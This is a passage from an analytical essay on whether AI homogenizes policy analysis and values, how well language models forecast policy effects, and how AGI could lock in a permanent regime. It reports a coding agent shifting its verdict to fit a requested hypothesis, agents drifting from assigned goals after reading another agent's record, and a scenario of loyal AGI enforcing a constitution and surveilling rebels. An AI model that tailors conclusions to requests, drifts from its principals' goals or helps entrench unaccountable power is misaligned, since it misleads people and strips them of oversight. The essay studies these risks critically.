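| Statistical models produced | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Median overlap between two models in the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Teams or runs that included Eastern Europe | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Largest set of identical models | 3 | 18 | 17 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity and Claude Code exceeded it. Both agents' estimates were also broadly in line with the human ones. This is good evidence that agents don't all settle on one standard analysis. But the conclusion seems too generous to Codex, whose models were much more alike than the human teams'. Claude Code produced three times as many models, but they were about as varied as the human ones, and its duplicates came mostly from repeated checks on a single preferred analysis.

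Agents can also share a habit that people don't have. Claude Code's main analysis normally included both the number of immigrants in a country and the yearly inflow. None of the 342 models built by people used both as main variables. The choice may be sensible, but if it were a mistake, everyone who relied on Claude Code would tend to make it.

The researchers then told the agents to choose the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. Officials on opposite sides of an issue could therefore get opposite verdicts from the same system. This variety doesn't help a society learn, because the verdicts reflect what each side asked for rather than how the policy worked in practice.

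### When models learn from the people they influence

Users also influence models, because developers train new versions partly on what people write and prefer. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this feedback can make a population increasingly certain of a false belief. In the paper's mathematical model, one AI system and many people all try to estimate the same quantity.

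1. Each person makes observations and tells the AI system their current estimate.
2. The system combines everyone's estimates and reports the result.
3. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier estimate.
4. The system learns from the new estimates, which people now hold with more confidence than the evidence justifies.

The loop feeds on itself when

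number of people × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Here λ₁ is the weight that the AI system gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the system's report, where 1 means as much weight as their own. If both weights are 0.1, the product of group size and both weights is 0.5 for a group of 50, which eventually finds the truth. For a group of 200, the product is 2, and its members become very confident in a wrong answer.

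The proof shows that the answer will be wrong but does not give the size of the error. Larger groups will not necessarily fail, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues point out. Fact-checking and anything an AI system learns from sources other than its users also counteract the loop.

Qiu and colleagues looked for such a loop in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all subjects, variety fell for both models.

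They also checked whether these trends changed when the site switched to a newer version of a model. A sudden change then would suggest that the model played a part, because most other influences on what people write change gradually. By their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

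Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, which seems right because people may have started bringing different tasks to the new versions, and the data can't show that the models had learned from users' earlier messages. The rise among GPT-3.5-turbo users also shows that AI use can go along with more variety. Qiu and colleagues suggest people may be getting better at using what the models can do.

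### Two routes to a single set of values

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses a mathematical model and computer simulations to examine how a whole population's values might converge. Its results follow from the model's assumptions and are not observations of real people.

Everyone in the model has a personal AI assistant that keeps an estimate of its user's values. People's values move toward those that suit their local circumstances, those of the people they know, and those their assistant expresses. In one version, the developer also builds a fixed set of written values into every assistant.

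Suppose two groups live in different circumstances, so that values at +1 on some scale suit one group and values at −1 suit the other. The developer's values are at 0. In the long run, each group's distance from the middle is

w / (w + d + 2s)

where w is how strongly people learn from their own circumstances, d is the pull of the developer's values, and s is the influence of other people. The table uses 0.05 for w, and either 0 or 0.05 for the others.

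| Influences on the groups | Distance from the middle |
|---|---|
| Only their own circumstances | 1.00 |
| Developer's values as well | 0.50 |
| Other people as well | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.25 |

The social route doesn't require AI, and Mill described something like it in 1859. The developer's route is newer, and it works even if the two groups have no contact. In Derex and Boyd's experiment, separation helped groups keep different ideas, but two isolated countries whose citizens all used the same assistant would lose some of that protection. Tomašev and colleagues also simulated two people who never meet but whose assistants learn from each other's output, and the assistants' estimates of their users' values converged.

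The model treats any move toward the middle as a loss because it assumes each group's starting values suit it best. Real groups sometimes hold values that harm their members or their neighbours, and a written rule against cruelty could make such groups both more alike and better. The formula also puts the developer's values exactly halfway between the two groups' values. If they were closer to one group's, the other group would have to move further.

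But distinct groups survived when people in the simulations could drop contacts with very different values and find others with similar values. Developers might also preserve variety by writing principles that vary with the context, which Tomašev and colleagues mention as a possible way forward.

### How AI could add variety

Whether AI makes institutions more alike depends partly on what they would have done without it. A legislature that now passes national model bills, for example, might end up with a more original bill even if it used AI to draft it.

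AI can also combine ideas when no single official knows all of them. Few town engineers have read much about both Danish labour policy and Brazilian tax letters, but a language model's training data probably covers both. Combining separate discoveries produced the best remedies in the Montpellier experiment, and AI could make such combinations far more common. But it would still need separate discoveries to combine, and those might become rarer if every group started from the same suggestions, or if good advice gave people less reason to learn for themselves.

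Using several AI systems together might also help, although Jiang and colleagues warn that different AI models often give similar answers, so a group of them may be less diverse than it appears. With the coding agents, however, the median overlap between a model built by Claude Code and one built by Codex was 0.55, compared with 0.70 between two built by Codex. Someone who already used Codex would therefore get more variety by adding Claude Code than by running Codex again. When Alizadeh and colleagues told both agents to assume that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the agents also changed different parts of their analyses. But human teams' models overlapped even less with the agents', at 0.45 for Codex and 0.38 for Claude Code, so a group that wanted variety would have good reason to include people.

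Users can also ask for something less obvious. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The most effective ones reduced the top idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled, so some of the apparent variety may have been in wording rather than ideas. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose that AI more generally makes language more varied while making the underlying ideas more alike.

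People who keep looking can often find uncommon ideas, even without rewording. Someone who drew ten of the 750 metaphors about time at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one without a river. If councils each accepted the first answer, most would end up with the same one. They could preserve much more variety by asking several models for many options and choosing the one that suited local conditions. This takes time and some awareness of the problem, so an AI company could do more by making varied answers the default.

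### From similar texts to similar laws

Most of this research measures texts and ideas rather than laws or institutions. The studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer pooled cover open-ended creative exercises, idea generation, writing and visual art. The coding-agent study is closer to government work because officials commission analyses of that kind, but it doesn't track what anyone did with the analyst's conclusion.

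Similar advice might have little effect on laws. Budgets, courts, voters and habit can all block a suggestion, and many American cities failed to adopt even changes that had worked in their own trials. Places that received identical advice could therefore still adopt different policies. The risk that laws become alike is probably greatest where officials have too little time to revise what they are given, as with ALEC's model bills.

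Measuring the effect on laws would require new methods. Hertel-Fernandez could trace ALEC's influence with plagiarism-detection software because legislators copied ALEC's wording. Such software would miss the same provision written in fifty different ways, which an AI system can do. An AI system can also give two quite different bills the same stock phrases, which might make them look more alike than they are. Researchers would need to compare what the bills require, who is exempt and who enforces them. They would also have to separate AI's influence from that of parties and national networks, for example by comparing similar councils that began using the same AI system at different times.

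## Whether AI can replace real trials with predictions

If an AI system could predict what a law would do, a society would have less reason to test it on people. Arkansas might have learned that thousands of people would lose their insurance under its work requirement before any of them did. Governments would also gain less by waiting for a neighbour to go first, because each could get a prediction for almost nothing. Societies would no longer need to try different policies to find out what works, though they would still need different policies to suit different people.

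Researchers have tried three ways of getting such predictions from language models. The simplest is to describe a policy and ask how large its effect will be. Another is to have the model play the people affected, each with a profile taken from an interview or survey, and compare the answers of those who get the policy with the answers of those who don't. The most ambitious is to let many simulated people work and pay taxes in a simulated economy, then change the rules.

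### Forecasting results that nobody has published

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social-science experiments, including unpublished ones, often better than human experts did. According to the economist Bickley, in the version that *Nature* published in 2026, GPT-4 simulated respondents in 70 American experiments that had involved almost 120,000 people. It ranked the treatments well, but its estimates of their effects were about double the actual size.

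*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. This figure is hard to interpret because the models may have been trained on the published results. The models were least accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, and societies differ a great deal on all three.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, took steps to avoid this problem. She collected plans that economists had registered before running their trials, and kept those whose findings first appeared after a model's training data ended. The models had no web access. For each effect, they gave a forecast and a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. The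 table gives the average squared error, which penalizes large misses heavily.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.1, an older model | 0.030 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
| No effect | 0.040 |

Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, about a quarter of what an extra year of high school adds to Brazilian test scores. It also got the size of effects nearly right, while GPT-4 had exaggerated them. For five of the six models, 75% to 83% of results fell inside their 80% ranges. Forecasts with wider ranges had larger errors, so a government could tell which forecasts to trust less.

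This is the best evidence so far that AI can predict the results of real trials. But Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with experts' forecasts of the same trials. Her sample also favours studies with detailed plans, whose results may be the easiest to forecast. And someone had already judged each intervention promising enough to test and could say exactly what to measure, which is rarely true of a new form of government.

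### Simulated people

A 2024 project suggested that language models could stand in for particular people. Researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model, which simulated each person. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, the simulations matched people's answers to a standard American survey 85% as well as those people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later.

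Simulated people have done much worse on new questions. In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026) built each "digital twin" from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. They tested the twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
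|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Even random answers score fairly high on measures of this kind, so 85% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The twins predicted the average person's answer about as accurately as a survey of ten people.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found errors of about two percentage points on presidential approval and voting intention, but up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They wrote for a survey firm with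 a stake in the answer, though their result agrees with the other tests.

Even if AI could simulate people's answers realistically, it might still misjudge how much a policy would change them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used LLMs to simulate 59,508 participants in a trial of 11 climate messages across 62 countries. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as predictions from simple statistical models fitted to human data, but the errors in the estimated effects were twice as large. When Li and Ji chose the instructions that made individual answers most realistic, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

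The errors were largest for people's actions, as opposed to their beliefs. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with taking action (0.11). Among one model's simulated participants, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the instructions. The models seem to have predicted behaviour from attitudes, which would be a serious flaw in a tool for judging laws.

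*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' predictions with the results of two field trials in which official records showed who got vaccinated against COVID-19. In the Swedish trial, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models that had received extra training on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

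The researchers then trained the models on a fifth of the participants in each trial and had them predict the results for the rest. The models predicted vaccination rates well, but their estimates of the treatments' effects reflected chance patterns in that small sample and were not clearly more accurate than a forecast of no effect. In rural Ghana, a large cash payment appeared to reduce vaccination by 7 points in the sample, but it raised vaccination by 11 points among the remaining participants.

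Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and fairly small open-weight models, and Li and Ji used lightweight ones such as GPT-4o-mini. More capable models might do better, so these results don't contradict Vivalt's. But they show that a simulation can pass every check a government can run and still be wrong about the policy.

### New rules and simulated economies

Institutions work through groups as well as individuals. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of people discussing foreign-policy choices, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. The treatments moved simulated and human groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to decide which treatments are worth testing on people. However, the human results had been public since 2022, so they may have been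 in the model's training data.

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing predictions about institutions. It studied five changes to the rules under which users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, write corrections to misleading posts. One change paid users 5 to 50 yuan for an accepted correction. For each change, forecasters predicted whether four measures of activity would be above, below or in line with their earlier trends. GPT-6 Astra was right 67% of the time, and 12 human forecasters averaged 50%.

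When models instead guided a simulation of daily activity on the platform, the results barely matched real activity, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. Astra's better score on direction is encouraging, but all five changes happened before its training data ended. Fan and colleagues also warn that they can't be sure the rules caused the changes in activity.

Simulated economies have been checked against reality even less. In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated workers with invented biographies decide how much to work under different tax rates and vote on who should set those rates. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that an AI tax planner made a simulated society more equal without much loss of output. Both papers tested their taxes inside their own simulations, so the results apply to real economies only if real workers would respond as the simulated ones did. Real workers can also emigrate,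 hire accountants or lobby for exemptions.

Simulation can produce better predictions than asking a model directly. The Living Library's *automated social science language models as scientist and subjects* describes simulated auctions whose results closely matched auction theory, although the same model predicted the prices poorly when simply asked for them. Simulation may work best for institutions like auctions, whose rules determine most of what participants do.

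### Choosing among fifty policies

Imperfect predictions can still be very useful. Suppose a government has fifty candidate policies whose effects follow a normal distribution, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If it tests all fifty perfectly, the best one will have an effect of about 2.25 on average. If it adopts the policy with the highest prediction instead, it can expect an effect of

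(correlation between predictions and true effects) × 2.25.

| How the government chooses | Average effect of the chosen policy |
|---|---|
| At random | 0 |
| Highest prediction, correlation 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Highest prediction, correlation 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Perfect trials of the three highest, correlation 0.8 | about 2.1 |
| Perfect trials of the five highest, correlation 0.8 | almost 2.2 |
| Perfect trials of all fifty | 2.25 |

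If predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with actual outcomes, choosing the policy with the best prediction yields four-fifths of the possible benefit without any trials. A policy often ranks first partly because the model overrated it, and a few trials will expose most such mistakes. Three trials recover about two-thirds of the remaining benefit and five recover about four-fifths, provided the trials are sound, which many of China's pilots were not.

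A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic but not absurd. If Astra's forecasts are well calibrated, Vivalt's figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.75 with the true effects, after she removes the noise in the trials. But her sample mixes very different interventions and outcomes. Predicting that cash will change spending more than a leaflet will is probably easier than ranking fifty versions of a pension reform.

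As in Strumpf's model, the government might also want to test policies with uncertain effects before policies with slightly better average forecasts, since it can drop the ones that fail. Vivalt found that ranking policies by an optimistic forecast, which the result had only a 10% chance of exceeding, would replace 21% to 40% of those in the top tenth. Some of the uncertainty in these forecasts is only noise from small trials, so a government shouldn't rely too heavily on such a ranking.

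If ten countries use the same predictor to choose among these fifty policies, they all adopt the same one and share any mistake, as in other cases of algorithmic monoculture. They could avoid much of this by trying different policies from the predictor's shortlist and copying whichever works best.

The mistakes may also follow a pattern. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins behave more rationally than people. A predictor with this flaw might have failed to predict the confusion that led people in Arkansas to lose their insurance. Every state that used it would get overly optimistic predictions for policies that depend on people reading their mail.

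### What past data can't settle

People change their behaviour when the rules change, so patterns observed under one policy may not hold under another. Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. For example, people who save little while they expect a state pension may save much more if the government abolishes it. Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found a related failure in psychology experiments. Models that predicted behaviour from written descriptions could be wildly wrong under new conditions, sometimes predicting the opposite of the true relationship, and the usual checks did not reveal these errors.

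New institutions also produce outcomes that nobody has data on. A parliament chosen by lottery, with full power to make laws, has almost no modern record. A model could extrapolate from juries and citizens' assemblies, but neither has to pass a budget or survive a campaign to abolish it. The parts of a new arrangement may work differently together than they do separately, as in Danish labour policy.

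Better models should reduce both problems. A model that captured why people save could predict what they would do without a pension, much as an engineer can predict how a new bridge will bear weight. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on data from 210 experiments brought its predictions for studies outside that data 26% closer to the human answers. Vivalt's newer models also did better than GPT-5.1, though the most recent ones differ little from each other.

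Some uncertainty would remain even with a perfect understanding of people, because a new institution's fate can depend on accidents such as who leads it first. Even a very good model would therefore predict a range of outcomes. People would also need a reason to trust its predictions about unfamiliar institutions. The most convincing reason would be a record of correct predictions about earlier ones, which people would have had to build.

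The third difficulty is that people's values come partly from the arrangements they live under. People raised in a community that shares its property may think private wealth is selfish, while their cousins outside think the community is stifling. Even if an AI system correctly predicted that most people would come to approve of such a community after ten years in it, the prediction would not show whether to judge the community by the values people have now or by the ones they would acquire. Their later approval could reflect insight, habit or indoctrination.

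Living under an arrangement can also reveal what a person values. Mill learned from his breakdown what his upbringing had lacked. A more capable adviser might have warned his father, but only if it already had that information.

### When predictions could displace trials

Prediction could reasonably replace a trial when the choice resembles many earlier ones, the model has predicted unpublished results of the same kind well, and the government can easily reverse a mistake. The wording of a tax letter meets these conditions, but a new pension system does not, and none of these studies shows that a model could predict how one would turn out.

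Predictions would often replace guesses rather than trials. Vivalt points out that governments frequently have no good evidence and have to guess, so a forecast is useful if it is more accurate than the guess. A forecast may also be the best available guide when a trial would be unethical or would take a generation.

In most other cases, predictions and trials work better together. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka propose using predictions inside a randomized trial. Researchers predict outcomes for everyone, observe real outcomes for some people, and use those to measure and correct for the predictions' errors. In Batistoni and colleagues' Swedish trial, this helped as much as adding up to 15% more participants, though a simple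 regression on four survey questions did nearly as well. Hullman, Broska and colleagues note in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) that researchers still have little guidance on when simulated participants alone can support valid conclusions.

Vivalt suggests concentrating research where forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a decision. That would make better use of real trials and could justify more ambitious ones. But a government that looked only at cost might stop running trials and rely on predictions, leaving the models to depend on results from increasingly old trials. The models would probably still forecast the effects of familiar policies well for years. Their errors would grow as society changed, though, and people might not notice because there would be few new trials to check the forecasts against.

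## Whether AI could make one arrangement permanent

A government that relied on predictions for too long could start running trials again once it noticed its mistakes. If every country adopted the same pension system, any of them could later try a different one, and variety might return. Reversibility therefore matters more than how alike societies are at any one moment, because a world that couldn't change could not correct the mistakes it had already made.

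*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. In it, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of society becomes locked in when uncertainty about its long-run form falls sharply. By this definition, an arrangement is locked in even if its rulers could change it, as long as they almost certainly never will. As they acknowledge, a drawback of the definition is that it treats a rash decision to freeze society the same as a well-considered view that people remain free to revise, although only the first ends discovery.

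### How temporary power could become permanent

A regime could make itself permanent in stages, without knowing at the start how to last forever. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for 10 years. It uses that time to find a way to last another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

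Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. The table shows three invented regimes, each with a 10% risk in its first decade. For the second and third, each later period is twice as long as the one before.

| Risk of losing power | Still in power after 150 years | After 10,000 years | After 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | 21% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
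| 10% in every period | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 10% in the first period, then half as much in each later one | 82% | 81% | 81% |

The second regime may last a very long time, but it will eventually lose power. Its yearly risk of losing power halves each time its age doubles, and *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) shows that a regime can last forever only if its risk falls faster than that. The third regime's risk does fall faster, and it has about an 81% chance of never losing power.

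### What ended past regimes

No regime in history has come close to what the third row describes. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles. The analogy shows only that past change doesn't guarantee future change, so his argument depends on whether AI could remove the things that ended earlier regimes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four.

| Cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
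|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government, or territory that nobody can conquer |
| Ageing and death | Successors have different views | Rulers who don't age, or AI systems in their place |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | A time when nobody has anything major left to invent |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI soldiers and police |

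AI-enforced institutions are central to MacAskill's argument. He assumes that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden and his co-authors define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. A dominant country could then make a constitution permanent in four steps.

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
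2. It gives the AGI the power to do so, for example by making all military and police AI obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places.
4. It regularly restarts the original copy to check that newer versions, which learn as they work, still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty in a similar way if each could verify how the other's systems worked.

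A global concentration of power would remove the pressure rival countries exert. MacAskill expects that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, even a small lead would grow quickly and put one country or alliance far ahead. A world dictator might later choose to share power, but would never have to defend a decision to anyone who disagreed.

Settling space could instead make a division permanent. An attacker would have to cross many light-years in plain view, and a defender could surround a star system with dust that would destroy fast-moving ships. If defence is that much easier than attack, whoever claims a star system first might hold it indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not, but is not confident.

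Immortality would let rulers stay in office without successors. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to copy his mind and fill the Politburo, the army and the police with the copies. Ending ageing alone may make less difference. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if he did not age. The copies matter more because they would also replace subordinates who might be disloyal.

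People could also pass on their values by designing their successors. Most new minds will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. If a dictator could make a population incapable of disapproving of him, he would not need to spy on it. Even without a dictator, each generation might give the next its own moral views, losing whatever progress comes from young people seeing things differently.

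The last mechanism is self-modification, which would let people make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of his faith that no evidence could change his mind, and a party loyalist could do the same to prove her devotion. MacAskill worries about this mostly in cases where such people will hold power for a very long time.

### How likely lock-in is

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. Variance measures how widely the possible futures differ in value. If the future now has even odds of being wonderful or worthless, a fall of a third would mean that by 2100 an informed observer could be about 79% sure which it will be. MacAskill gives no calculation for his estimate, so it is a personal judgement.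 Even if he is right, most of the uncertainty will remain.

The estimate depends partly on how soon he expects AI to transform the world. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. He also points out that powerful people have often tried to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. But the Catholic Church still lost much of Europe to Protestantism less than two centuries later.

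Others are less convinced. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) disputes MacAskill's broader claim that societies are easy to shape early on and become rigid later. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he named lock-in as a weak point of his case and called his treatment of it hand-wavy. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing detail.

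### Storing and enforcing values

Writing preserves only what the writer thought to record, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could instead store a whole AI mind that had discussed many hard cases with the founders, and consult it whenever a new case came up.

Extra copies would protect the stored mind from damage. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting a particular digit wrong, and the errors are independent, a majority vote among three copies would be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among nine copies about once in 80 million. But if all the copies have the same design flaw, they will make the same mistake, and a majority vote won't correct it. This is the problem with algorithmic monoculture.

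Storing values isn't enough to preserve them, because AI systems that act in the world have to keep learning, and learning might change their values. The institution could reset its systems often, test them in simulated crises and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. It could also start fresh copies of the original mind to judge difficult cases. If a particular argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from encountering it. An institution that cared only about keeping its values would have a reason to prevent discovery, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

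Loyal AI systems could also watch everyone who might rebel. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly comparable to a human brain's, so watching one person around the clock would have cost nearly $90,000 a year. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every decade, and a country with AGI would probably be much richer.

The argument depends on four assumptions.

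- Somebody builds AGI.
- People can make AGI reliably loyal to a chosen set of values, given enough time and money.
- One institution or alliance has uncontested military and economic power.
- Its leaders want the arrangement to last and will pay for it.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, and say much less about whether anyone will attempt it. They are most confident about storing values and preventing disruption, and less confident about loyalty. They think a society willing to stagnate could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years, though they defend a minimum probability of only 20%.

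### Error, rivals and outside shocks

Evidence about the loyalty of current AI systems is mixed. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested AI agents that had to maximize profits for a fictional hedge fund. Recent agents held to this goal well under pressure, but often abandoned it after reading the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted from it. Resetting an AI system would erase such a record, but the fresh copy would still need a briefing on what had happened since its creation, and that briefing could reflect the same drift.

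Researchers also don't agree on how to recognize disloyalty. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers have no standard way to tell drift from sensible adaptation, such as changing priorities in response to new intelligence. These are problems with today's systems, and a rich institution could work on them for decades, but it would have to solve them almost perfectly to last for millions of years.

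Hanson, who argues in his theory of cultural drift that modern values change too freely, doubts that immortality would make values permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he notes that firms, cities and nations can survive indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software also deteriorates, even though it doesn't age. Hanson also doubts that one group will take over the world, and notes that immortal beings could easily keep competing.

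A reader of MacAskill's summary argued that groups that freeze their values will lose to groups that can adapt. This seems right while rivals exist, but a regime that already controls the world could prevent new ones from forming. Another reader thought societies around distant stars would drift apart because messages between them take so long. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that each expedition could carry the same stored values and an agreed procedure for settling differences. This works only if the values stay fixed during the journey, so it also depends on the loyalty assumption.

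Hanson also warns that attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill has suggested limiting each country's population and having humanity reflect for a long time before making irreversible choices. An authority strong enough to enforce these measures might become permanent. This is a good reason to make any such arrangement explicitly temporary, as MacAskill has since proposed for global governance.

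Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate that nature has about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. An AI-run institution could face a lower risk because it would not need crops or sunlight. Hanson expects an Earth-based power to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. If so, lock-in would not be literally permanent, but a bad regime could still last until then.

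A society can also survive a shock and be badly suited to the world that follows. In Tomašev and colleagues' model, AI assistants pull people toward values they held in the past. If conditions change steadily, and leaving aside the influence of other people, people's values trail behind by an amount proportional to

1 + α/λ

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user. If both are 0.1, people's values trail twice as far behind as they would without AI. If the assistant updates a tenth as fast, they trail eleven times as far behind. No ruler has to intend this result, and assistants that adapt quickly would avoid most of it.

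### Whether agreement would reflect learning

People might also come to agree without being forced, which could be a sign that they have learned something. People who disagree about euthanasia often disagree about what would happen if a country allowed it, and AI could help settle such questions. World Values Survey data show that societies move toward secular values and self-expression as they industrialize and then shift to knowledge-based work. Slavery was once common and now has few open defenders, and a world that had given up its worst ideas would be less varied but better.

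In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that free reflection would lead most people to the right values, even with very capable AI to help them. People naturally see a trend toward their own values as progress, but it could have other causes, such as the needs of an industrial economy, which may not last, or pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

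Current agreement may also be shallow. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth because they help with almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, those who care most about pleasure may want very different lives from those who care most about fulfilling their own plans. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to people who set off from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles.

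Their main argument is philosophical. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that few people will want to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to end up with the same values.

These replies make agreement among societies weak evidence of learning, but not a bad sign. Agreement would be much stronger evidence if the societies reached it separately. If twenty countries each abolish a punishment after running their own trials, the idea has been tested twenty times, but it may not have been tested at all if they all followed the same AI adviser. Even a society that has found the right answer loses little by keeping the ability to reverse its decision.

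### Trade between people who disagree

People who never agree may still be able to give one another most of what they want. Suppose two groups share 100 plots of land near a city and 100 far away. The first group values a near plot at 10 and a far one at 1, while the second values every plot at 1. If they divide both kinds equally, the first group gets 550 and the second gets 100. If the first group takes 90 near plots and the second takes everything else, the first gets 900 and the second gets 110.

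MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine this on a much larger scale. Most people might want a pleasant version of ordinary life and be content with the Milky Way, while a minority who wanted to create as much happiness as possible could have the other galaxies. MacAskill used to judge that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. Partly because of arguments like this one, he now judges it to be 5% to 10%.

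Trade helps less when groups want the same resources for incompatible uses, such as worshipping different gods. One group could also threaten to do something that another finds abhorrent, and on some moral views, carrying out even a few such threats would outweigh most of the good in the future. A majority could ban things that only a minority values. And if very few people hold power, many views will have nobody to bargain for them.

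Groups also need to trust each other to keep their promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very capable AI to make contracts much easier to enforce. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that countries could use AI to make irrevocable commitments, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would badly harm them. A contract that nobody can break could make a mistake permanent unless it includes a way to revise its terms.

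### Communities that seal themselves off

AI could also preserve differences so thoroughly that nobody learns from them. For example, members of a Christian community might teach their children at home and believe that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old. Today, the parents have to check every book and website, and often have to settle for duller novels and weaker textbooks. When their children grow up, they meet people who disagree with them, and they may struggle to find work outside the community.

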